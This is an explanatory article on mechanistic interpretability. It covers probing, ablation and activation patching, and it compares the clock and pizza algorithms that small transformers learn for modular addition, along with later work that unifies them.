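# Neural networks whose algorithms proved messier than their first explanations

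## What counts as a mechanistic explanation, and how one can be too tidy

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, until the network's outputs match the desired ones. Nobody writes down the method the network should follow, so a trained network can answer correctly while the people who trained it do not know how it does so. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They look for a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the steps by which a trained network's internal parts turn an input into an output.

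In some of the field's best-known explanations, a network's weights appeared to implement a short, neat algorithm. For several of these networks, researchers later found that the network computes its answers another way, in several ways at once, or in a format the first tools could not detect. Occasionally, further research produced a tidy explanation again, but at a different level of description.

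Explaining a neural network is hard even with full access to it. Anyone with the weights can write out the whole network as one enormous formula, but Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that such a formula would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific case. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) locate what is missing using three levels that David Marr proposed in 1982 for any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation and want to find its algorithm.

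### The parts of a small network

Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number p, here 12. If the hours are numbered 0 to 11, with 0 standing for twelve, there are 144 possible pairs of inputs. A network built by hand with two neurons can get all of them right.

The network first turns each input token (a word, a piece of a word or, here, a number) into an embedding, the learned vector that represents the token inside the network. Embeddings in real networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example needs only one, so the embedding of 9 is 9.

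In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in the input has its own vector. Attention lets one position take in a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, using several parallel units called heads, each with its own weighting. For example, if the two inputs are 9 and 5, a head that weights them equally gives their average, 7, and doubling that gives their sum, 14.

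A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The number before that last step is the pre-activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without some such bend, any stack of layers of weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum, and no weighted sum wraps round at 12. The two neurons here are

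n₁ = ReLU(total − 11) and n₂ = ReLU(total − 12).

Their difference is 0 for totals up to 11 and 1 from 12 upwards, so the network can compute

result = total − 12 × (n₁ − n₂).

For 9 + 5, the neurons output 3 and 2, and the result is 14 − 12 = 2. For 3 + 5, both output 0, and the result stays at 8.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Here the logit of candidate c can be 2 × result × c − c². If the result is 2, candidate 2 scores 4, candidates 1 and 3 score 3 each, and every other candidate scores 0 or less.

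A recurrent network would instead compute the same sum by taking in one token at a time and updating a vector called the hidden state, which it carries forward. The hidden state might hold 9 after the first token and 14 after the second. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the residual stream, the running vector at each position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as an information highway that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers in any of these vectors are called activations.

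### What each test can answer

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the field's techniques for non-experts, divides them into those that observe a network's internal state, to see what the model represents, and those that alter that state, to see what the model uses. The clock network shows why this difference matters.

A probe is an observing tool, a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. Probes test whether information is present in a form the probe can read, which doesn't show how the network uses it. The network multiplies n₂ by 12 and uses it to cancel the growth of n₁. But whenever the total is 12 or more, n₂'s output happens to equal the correct answer (2, for 9 + 5). A probe on that neuron would be perfect on all 66 such pairs, and a researcher might well conclude, wrongly, that the network keeps its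 answer there. Millière and Buckner offer the comparison of a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out from the ripples which block letters somebody had thrown in, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

Worse, a probe can succeed even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random, untrained weights, from probing and even from causal analyses. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to detect social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

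Ablation removes a part's contribution to show what the network loses without it. The two standard ways to do this, setting the part to zero or to its average, can give very different results. With n₂ set to zero, the clock network is still correct on the 89 pairs with totals up to 12 and fails on the other 55, for an accuracy of 62%. With n₂ set to its average over all pairs, about 1.53, the network is correct on only 12 pairs, or 8%. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note that projects differ on this choice, and relay the objection that both zeros and averages push a network into states it would never otherwise reach.

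The choice also affects faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task, and faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that a proposed circuit reproduces on its own. Somebody who proposed the clock network minus n₂ as the circuit could report 62% or 8%, depending on that choice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues which found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor decisions, so they reflect the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

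Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input, to find which part of the network carries the difference between the two inputs. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If copying one component's activation from a run about France makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. When the swap tests a stated hypothesis, researchers call it an interchange intervention. For example, if attention in the clock network passes on the total, copying the 14 from a run on 9 + 5 into a run on 3 + 5 should change the answer from 8 to 2, and it does.

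The direction of patching also matters. Copying only the two neurons' outputs, 3 and 2, from the run on 9 + 5 into the run on 3 + 5 gives −4, for which the answer 0 has the highest logit, so the neurons alone are not sufficient to carry the answer over. Copying their zeros from 3 + 5 into the run on 9 + 5 makes the network answer 11, so they are necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying from the working run into the altered one tests sufficiency, and the reverse tests necessity. Neither test rules out a second route to the same answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses this gap because patching results are often taken to show that some set of parts is *the* mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence together. Patching should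 restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to fresh examples.

### Why correct answers leave the algorithm open

Here are two procedures for clock addition:

- Add the two numbers and, if the total is 12 or more, subtract 12.
- Turn a clock hand through the first number of hours, then through the second, and look where it points.

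The two procedures agree on all 144 pairs, so accuracy can't show which one a network follows. A table of 144 memorised answers would score just as well. The hand-built network follows the first procedure. The second, done with angles, is the clock algorithm.

Trained networks differ in this way too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish them. The team then used interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carries the running parity, counting a set as adequate if the swap worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The networks therefore differ in which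 parts carry the parity, but this does not show that they use different algorithms.

He and colleagues also show that establishing a claim about a mechanism takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, where α is the permitted error probability. D* measures how much each trial helps to separate the actual network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. If two mechanisms give identical outputs and the experiment records only outputs, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. Experiments with access to the network's internals can do much better. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, the team certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A typical claim is that some set of at most k components carries the answer, which falls well short of describing an algorithm.

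Even when researchers examine a network's internals, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that both passed the interchange test perfectly, in 159 different placements. Larger layers increased the number of rival explanations, while training one network on several logic gates at once reduced it.

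These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the ambiguity persists in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that its structurally distinct circuits implement identical functions. If so, the explanations disagree only about which parts of the network do the computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* ran a comparable check on its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Whether two circuits amount to two mechanisms therefore has to be measured case by case, and the answer can depend on the level of description.

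### Three ways to be too tidy

The most basic way an explanation can fail is by fitting the network's embeddings and answers but describing the wrong algorithm between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation and the network to give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate values to match at each layer. Researchers can test two competing explanations by checking the activations where their predictions differ. If a network adds two numbers and then subtracts 12 if needed, some activation must distinguish 9 + 5, with a total of 14, from 1 + 1, with a total of 2. If it instead rotates by each number, like a clock hand, both sums end at the same position.

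The network may also run several algorithms in parallel, of which the researcher has found only one. A clock network might combine the wrap-around rule with memorised answers for common pairs, each adding to the logits. Patching the rule would change the answer, and the researcher's report would be correct but incomplete. Ablation can make the rule look less important than it is, because the remaining parts may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. In the extreme case, the network uses a bag of heuristics, many independent simple rules whose small contributions add up to the answer.

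The third failure comes from the tools, many of which assume linear representations, where each feature is stored as a direction or flat subspace of activation space. Suppose a network stores the hours as twelve points around a circle. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other, so a linear probe that predicts the hour as a number from 0 to 11 does badly, even though each point identifies its hour exactly. A researcher who trusted the probe would report that the information was missing, or would describe only the part the probe detected.

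In all three situations the corrected account tends to be messier, meaning that it has more parts, more exceptions or a longer description. An account can be messier in one of these ways and simpler in another. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The table of 144 answers is arguably a single entity with a very long description. A messier algorithm can also work just as well as a tidy one. The table is exactly as accurate as the rule, and a network that uses it has made no mistake. Tidiness doesn't settle which account is true either. In the XOR experiments, preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

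The difficulty of explaining neural networks completely has changed what laboratories work on. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic and argues that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons. From preliminary audits of one 32-billion-parameter language model,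 Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons, counting positive and negative outputs separately, have one main function. Even if that figure holds up, knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

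## Reading single networks: the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is a favourite test case in mechanistic interpretability because researchers can run a network on every possible pair of inputs, and there is always a nonlinear step to explain. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small transformer adds numbers by adding angles, which is the clock algorithm. A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different transformer gets the same answers by averaging points on a circle, which they called the pizza algorithm.

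### Addition by rotation

The hours on a 12-hour dial are 30° apart, so if 0 (or 12) is at 0°, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. This gives 10 + 3 = 1 without having to subtract 12.

A network has to do this with coordinates. It can store the number a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p is the angle covered by each step of one. Here 2π is a full turn in radians, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step moves. An ordinary dial has p = 12 and k = 1. Two standard identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

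cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 10 + 3, the two identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of 30°. Both multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, and the network needs its nonlinear step for this multiplication.

To score a candidate answer c, the network compares the candidate's position with that of the sum:

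logit(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This takes only a weighted sum of two coordinates the network already has. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour dial, the closest wrong answers score 0.87. With larger p, some wrong answers score much closer to the right answer's 1. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, where a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 on a circle with frequency k = 14. Their network separates such candidates from the right answer by adding up scores from several circles with different frequencies. On the k = 35 circle, the same candidate scores −0.990, so its total over the two circles is close to 0, while the right answer's total is 2. A candidate 16 away scores high on both circles (0.994 and 0.962) but scores −0.65 at k = 52.

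### The evidence from one trained network

Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, where it gives its answer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and the team worked out the network's method to explain it.

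They started with the embeddings. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct frequencies, and arbitrary embeddings would use all of them. The trained embeddings had appreciable strength at only six, and the later parts of the network used just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The team then checked the weights. A single matrix, the product of two weight matrices, converts the outputs of the 512 neurons into 113 logits. If the network follows the clock algorithm, this matrix should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine wave in c at each of the five frequencies. Those ten patterns reproduced the matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size. Each pattern also corresponds to a direction in the neurons' outputs, along which the neurons should produce a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a +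 b)). These formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along these directions. A weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, with one adjustable weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits.

They also ran ablations that removed waves instead of neurons. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they ablated the neurons' outputs, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those ten raised it from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

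Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, passed similar checks. Each used three or four frequencies, and the choice of frequencies varied.

This is much better evidence than most proposed circuits have. It shows that the neurons' outputs carry the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at a few frequencies and that the network depends on these values, but it doesn't show how the neurons produce them.

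### The missing step

Attention can do some of the multiplying. A head's weighting depends on the inputs, and the head multiplies that weighting by the vectors it passes on. In this network, the weight each head gives to the first input is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

where α and β are constants, and the second input gets the rest. If the head is also passing on cos(wa) and cos(wb), multiplying out produces a term in cos(wa)cos(wb), which is one of the products that the clock algorithm needs.

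But only two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two have opposite weightings that cancel out, so together they just make the embeddings larger. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU neurons, but a ReLU doesn't multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons are approximately combinations of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. Replacing those outputs with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The formulas describe what the neurons compute, but they don't explain how a ReLU produces the products when all it does is set negative inputs to zero.

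The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the nonlinear layer was still a black box. They later explained that layer, for pizza networks, as approximating an integral. The first question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) was still how a trained network uses its circles to do the addition.

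The gap matters because another algorithm can get from points on a circle to the right answer without multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and trained on 80% of them. They compared two one-layer transformers that differ only in their attention. Model B has standard attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Model A has constant attention, so every head gives both inputs the same fixed weight. Its attention can only add the two embeddings and cannot multiply them.

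Both models reached 100% accuracy and arranged their embeddings in circles. Someone who looked only at the embeddings and the answers would probably have concluded that both models used the clock algorithm.

The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two inputs' positions. Standard identities give its coordinates:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

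The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on the same line. Their distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, depends only on the difference between the inputs. The points closer to one answer's line than to any other's form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name. The network has to compute which slice the midpoint is in.

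In the earlier example of 10 + 3, the midpoint between 300° and 90° has coordinates (0.25, 0.067), so it lies at 15°, 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is the position of 1. For 0 + 1, the midpoint is also at 15°, but 0.97 from the centre.

Doubling the angle also resolves an ambiguity. Pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, along the same line. On the clock, 10 + 12 and 4 + 6 both equal 10, but the first pair's midpoint is at 330° and the second's is at 150°. Doubling these angles gives 660° and 300°, which are the same direction, the position of 10.

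ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle without multiplication. Two of them can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos(2t) to within about 0.17. If the midpoint is (x, y), the point at twice its angle therefore has a first coordinate of roughly |x| − |y|. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the second coordinate, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 10 + 3, the coordinates are 0.183 and 0.095, which give an angle of about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1.

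With exact doubling, the network would have the point at angle w(a + b) and distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Scoring each candidate against it, just as in the clock algorithm, gives

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock formula with an extra factor in front. The factor shrinks the margin but doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. For 10 + 3, the right answer beats its neighbours by 0.13 with the clock algorithm and by only 0.035 with the pizza algorithm.

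Zhong and colleagues found a more elaborate version of the doubling step in the weights of a related network, which has no attention and just adds the embeddings. One of its circles uses 44 neurons, each of which applies ReLU to a different weighted sum of x and y, plus a constant. The team fed in points at every angle t around the circle and combined the 44 outputs using the network's weights. The result closely followed a cosine wave in 2t, so these neurons double the angle. Running the neurons and plotting their combined output gives direct evidence about the inside of the network, but it doesn't explain why those 44 sets of weights have that effect.

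### Blind spots, and how several circles cover them

Averaging fails when the inputs are opposite each other. On the 12-hour dial, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which belongs to no slice. The clock algorithm can add 30° and 210° as easily as any other pair of angles.

With an odd number of points, such as 59, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The midpoints of the most nearly opposite pairs are only 0.027 from the centre, so for those pairs the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

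Using several circles helps here too. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and different pairs of inputs lie opposite each other on each circle. For example, two inputs that differ by 26 have a midpoint 0.027 from the centre of the circle with k = 17. On the circles with k = 3 and k = 44, the distances are 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can use those two circles to determine the answer.

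Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to a few principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They found that each successive pair of components contained a circle. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b with one circle, and it reached 100% with three.

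Model A also has three weaker circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has double the frequency of a main circle, and the 12-hour dial shows why that is useful. At double frequency each hour covers 60°, so 1 and 7 are no longer opposite but in the same place, at 60°. Their midpoint is there too, at full distance from the centre. Reversing its direction gives 240°, which is the position of 8 on the original dial. Likewise, 2 and 8 share the position 120°, and reversing it gives 300°, the position of 10. Both answers are correct. In general, an accompanying circle contributes

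−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle per step on the main circle. This doesn't even require a nonlinear step. It helps most when the inputs are opposite, exactly where the main circle fails. When the inputs are equal it votes against the right answer, but there the main circle is at its strongest.

In the finished Model A, these accompanying circles achieve only 16.7% accuracy alone, and removing them lowers the network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The paper does not explain why 99.7% is well above the 91.4% that three circles gave in the earlier test. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the accompanying circles matter early in training and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later prunes them.

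### Telling the algorithms apart from outside

The two algorithms should leave different traces in a network's behaviour, and Zhong and colleagues turned two of these into scores.

One test compares gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is a vector that shows how the logit responds to small changes in that embedding. In the clock algorithm the inputs multiply each other, so the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Differentiating the clock formula gives a gradient for a at the angle w(c − b) and a gradient for b at the angle w(c − a). The angle between them is w(a − b), so they are equal only when a = b. In the pizza algorithm the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are always equal.

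Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of inputs and candidate answer. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

The other score uses the logit of the correct answer, which is cos(0) = 1 for every pair of inputs in the clock algorithm but depends on the difference a − b in the pizza algorithm, where it is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference, measured the spread of correct logits within each group, and divided the average by the spread over all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is 0 if the difference determines the correct logit and close to 1 if it has almost no effect on it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The team considers scores up to 0.4 typical of pizza networks and higher scores typical of clock networks.

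The ideal values in this table follow from the formulas:

| | Ideal clock | Ideal pizza | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0% | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

An ideal clock has an undefined distance irrelevance score because its correct logits don't vary. For a real clock network, the score therefore measures the pattern of the network's imperfections.

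Zhong and colleagues also compared both formulas with all of Model A's logits, after isolating one circle at a time. On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock formula would explain about 80% even on a perfect pizza network, so the 75% is not a sign that Model A is partly a clock.

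From this they concluded that Model A is a pizza network and Model B is a clock network. They then used the two scores to sort many networks with intermediate settings.

### How much the patterns settle

The evidence that Model A does not use the clock algorithm is very strong. The clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplying the two inputs' coordinates. This multiplication would make the gradients for the two inputs differ, but in Model A they are almost identical. Model A's correct logits also vary with a − b, which they would not do under the clock formula.

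The case for the pizza algorithm is weaker than the scores suggest. Constant attention adds the two embeddings, so nearly everything Model A computes is a function of their sum. The exception is a direct connection that carries the second embedding forward separately. Any function of the sum has equal gradients with respect to the two embeddings, so Model A should have a gradient symmetricity near 100% whatever its neurons do with the sum. The score is more informative for networks that can multiply the embeddings. One such network, a wider transformer with standard attention that Zhong and colleagues eventually trained, also scored like a pizza network, with a symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

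Distance irrelevance has a similar limitation. Suppose a network skips the doubling step and scores each candidate by how close the midpoint is to that candidate's line. Its logits are then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × |cos(w(a + b − c)/2)|.

For the correct answer the second factor is 1, so the correct logits are the same as in the pizza algorithm. The gradients are also equal. Neither score can distinguish the two methods, even though only one of them doubles an angle. The full set of logits can distinguish them, because this formula would explain only about half the variance in a pizza network's logits. Zhong and colleagues report that this alternative is uncommon in trained networks.

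They also prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any weighted sum of the inputs' cosines and sines that treats a and b alike, so they define the pizza algorithm by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that if we call a network a pizza network because of these scores, we are claiming less about its internal steps than the description of midpoints and slices implies.

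Model B is harder to classify. An ideal clock has a gradient symmetricity of zero, because cos(w(a − b)) averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's is 33%, which is too far from zero to be sampling error. When Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula doesn't predict either. They conjecture that the last step, choosing the answer, becomes inexact once the other circles are removed. They report how well each formula fits Model A's logits, but not Model B's. Model B is clearly not an ideal pizza network, but the case for calling it a clock network rests largely on its resemblance to the one that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

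Later work has challenged that label. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two released models and found the same disc of midpoints in both. They also recomputed the two scores for many networks, using every combination of inputs and candidate answer for the gradients, and found that neither score always separates constant from standard attention. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of a single algorithm.

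Even the full set of logits can be misleading about which algorithm a network uses. Yip and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention, also with p = 59, and fitted both formulas to the complete output of one of them. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%. The clock formula explained 95% for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, so by this measure a network whose attention cannot multiply looks more like a clock than theirs does.

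The doubled frequencies explain this. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined, most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and slightly to twice that frequency. The weaker response adds a term of the same form as an accompanying circle does. For inputs 0°, 90° and 180° apart on the main circle, the pizza factor is 1, 0.71 and 0. Adding the extra term at half strength changes these values to 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, which is much closer to the constant factor of a clock. Differences in training may explain why Model A kept its pizza pattern, since Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01.

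Yip and colleagues found the pizza pattern by splitting each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. In the logits from the absolute-value part alone, the order reversed, with the pizza formula explaining 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

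## Training many networks: whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

Model A and Model B differ in their attention, but with only two networks it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between them comes from attention rather than chance. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained many more networks, with attention ranging between the two extremes, and concluded that networks switch from one algorithm to the other. In two later papers, an overlapping team argues that the networks all used the same algorithm.

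### From constant to learned attention

Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention, using a number α between 0 and 1 that they call the attention rate:

weight used = α × learned weight + (1 − α) × 1

At α = 0 the network has constant attention, like Model A, and at α = 1 it has ordinary attention, like Model B. A head that has learned to give the two inputs weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would use 0.95 and 0.55 at α = 0.5, so it could still favour the first input, but much less strongly.

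The team trained one-layer transformers with randomly chosen attention rates. The width (the number of entries in each embedding) was 128 in one set of runs and varied from 32 to 512 in another. Most of the networks reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the team kept these and sorted them by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

At width 128, networks with low attention rates mostly scored like pizzas and those with high rates like clocks. In wider networks the switch happened at a higher attention rate, and the boundary on a chart of rate against width was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because an attention weight is a single number at any width, while the other layers grow with the network and so do more of the computation. This would also explain why they eventually found a pizza network with ordinary attention at width 1,024.

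Constant attention all but guarantees high gradient symmetricity, so part of this pattern is built in. The change in distance irrelevance is better evidence, because constant attention doesn't force the correct logits to depend on a − b. The boundary's exact position depends on the cut-offs, which were 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance.

The scores change continuously across the boundary, so the networks don't fall neatly into two groups either. Zhong and colleagues think some networks at the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. They also followed one network with ordinary attention through training, and it showed a pizza-like pattern early on that gradually faded.

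### Networks without clean circles

The chart leaves out most of the networks because Zhong and colleagues included only those with circular embeddings. These made up 34.31% of the successful one-layer transformers. Among transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The choice between clock and pizza therefore describes only a minority of the networks at each depth.

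If the numbers lie on a circle, each of the circle's two coordinates is a wave with a single frequency. To test for this, Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of each network's embeddings, measured the share of each component's variance that came from its strongest frequency, and averaged the four shares. A single-frequency wave scores 100%, and an equal mixture of two frequencies scores 50%. A network needed an average of at least 99.5% to count as circular, so one whose components each had 1% of their variance at other frequencies would be excluded. Some of the excluded networks may have slightly blurred circles, while others may have none.

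In one of the paper's two examples, the first component is close to a straight line once the numbers are put in a suitable order. In the other, the first three components trace a looping curve in three dimensions. Such networks were more common with more layers and also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left it to future work to explain how these networks add.

McCracken and colleagues say the strange shapes are ordinary circles that look distorted because the plots pair components with different frequencies. They trained a network on addition modulo 91 and plotted its principal components in pairs. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, while a component with frequency 35 plotted against one with frequency 8 formed a looping curve.

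This explains the looping curves well, but it can't explain why so many networks failed the circularity test. The test scores each component separately, so two pure waves with different frequencies would both score 100%. The networks that failed must have had components that were not pure waves. That could still be harmless, because when two circles are almost the same size, principal component analysis can't reliably separate them and may return mixtures of the two. But neither paper reports how many of the excluded networks have such mixtures. The straight line also appears in a single component, so pairing components wrongly can't have produced it.

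Later authors have tended to overlook these networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), for example, describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues as part of the evidence.

### Adding with remainders

McCracken and colleagues propose that clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention, all follow one template. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

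The 12-hour dial is a convenient example because 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor. To add 8 and 11 on the dial, we can start with their remainders when divided by 3. Both are 2, and 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The remainders when divided by 4 are 0 and 3, which add up to 3, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is in both lists, so the answer is 7. Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset.

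Circles can do the same job. On a circle with frequency 4, each hour moves a third of the way round, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 all land on the same point. On a circle with frequency 3, each hour moves a quarter of the way round, so 3, 7 and 11 share a point. If a network adds up the clock algorithm's scores from both circles, 7 gets a total of 2, and the next highest, 4 and 10, get 1 each.

However, 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. One of Model A's circles has frequency 44, which is the same as frequency 15 in the opposite direction. Adding 1 to a number moves it 15/59 of a turn around this circle, or about a quarter. Adding 4 moves it 60/59 of a turn, which ends 6° past the starting point. The numbers 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 therefore sit next to each other, within an arc of 24°. A neuron that responds most strongly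 to 10 responds almost as strongly to 6 and 14, and slightly less to 2 and 18. The neuron roughly tests whether a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The test becomes less accurate further from 10, because 4 doesn't divide 59.

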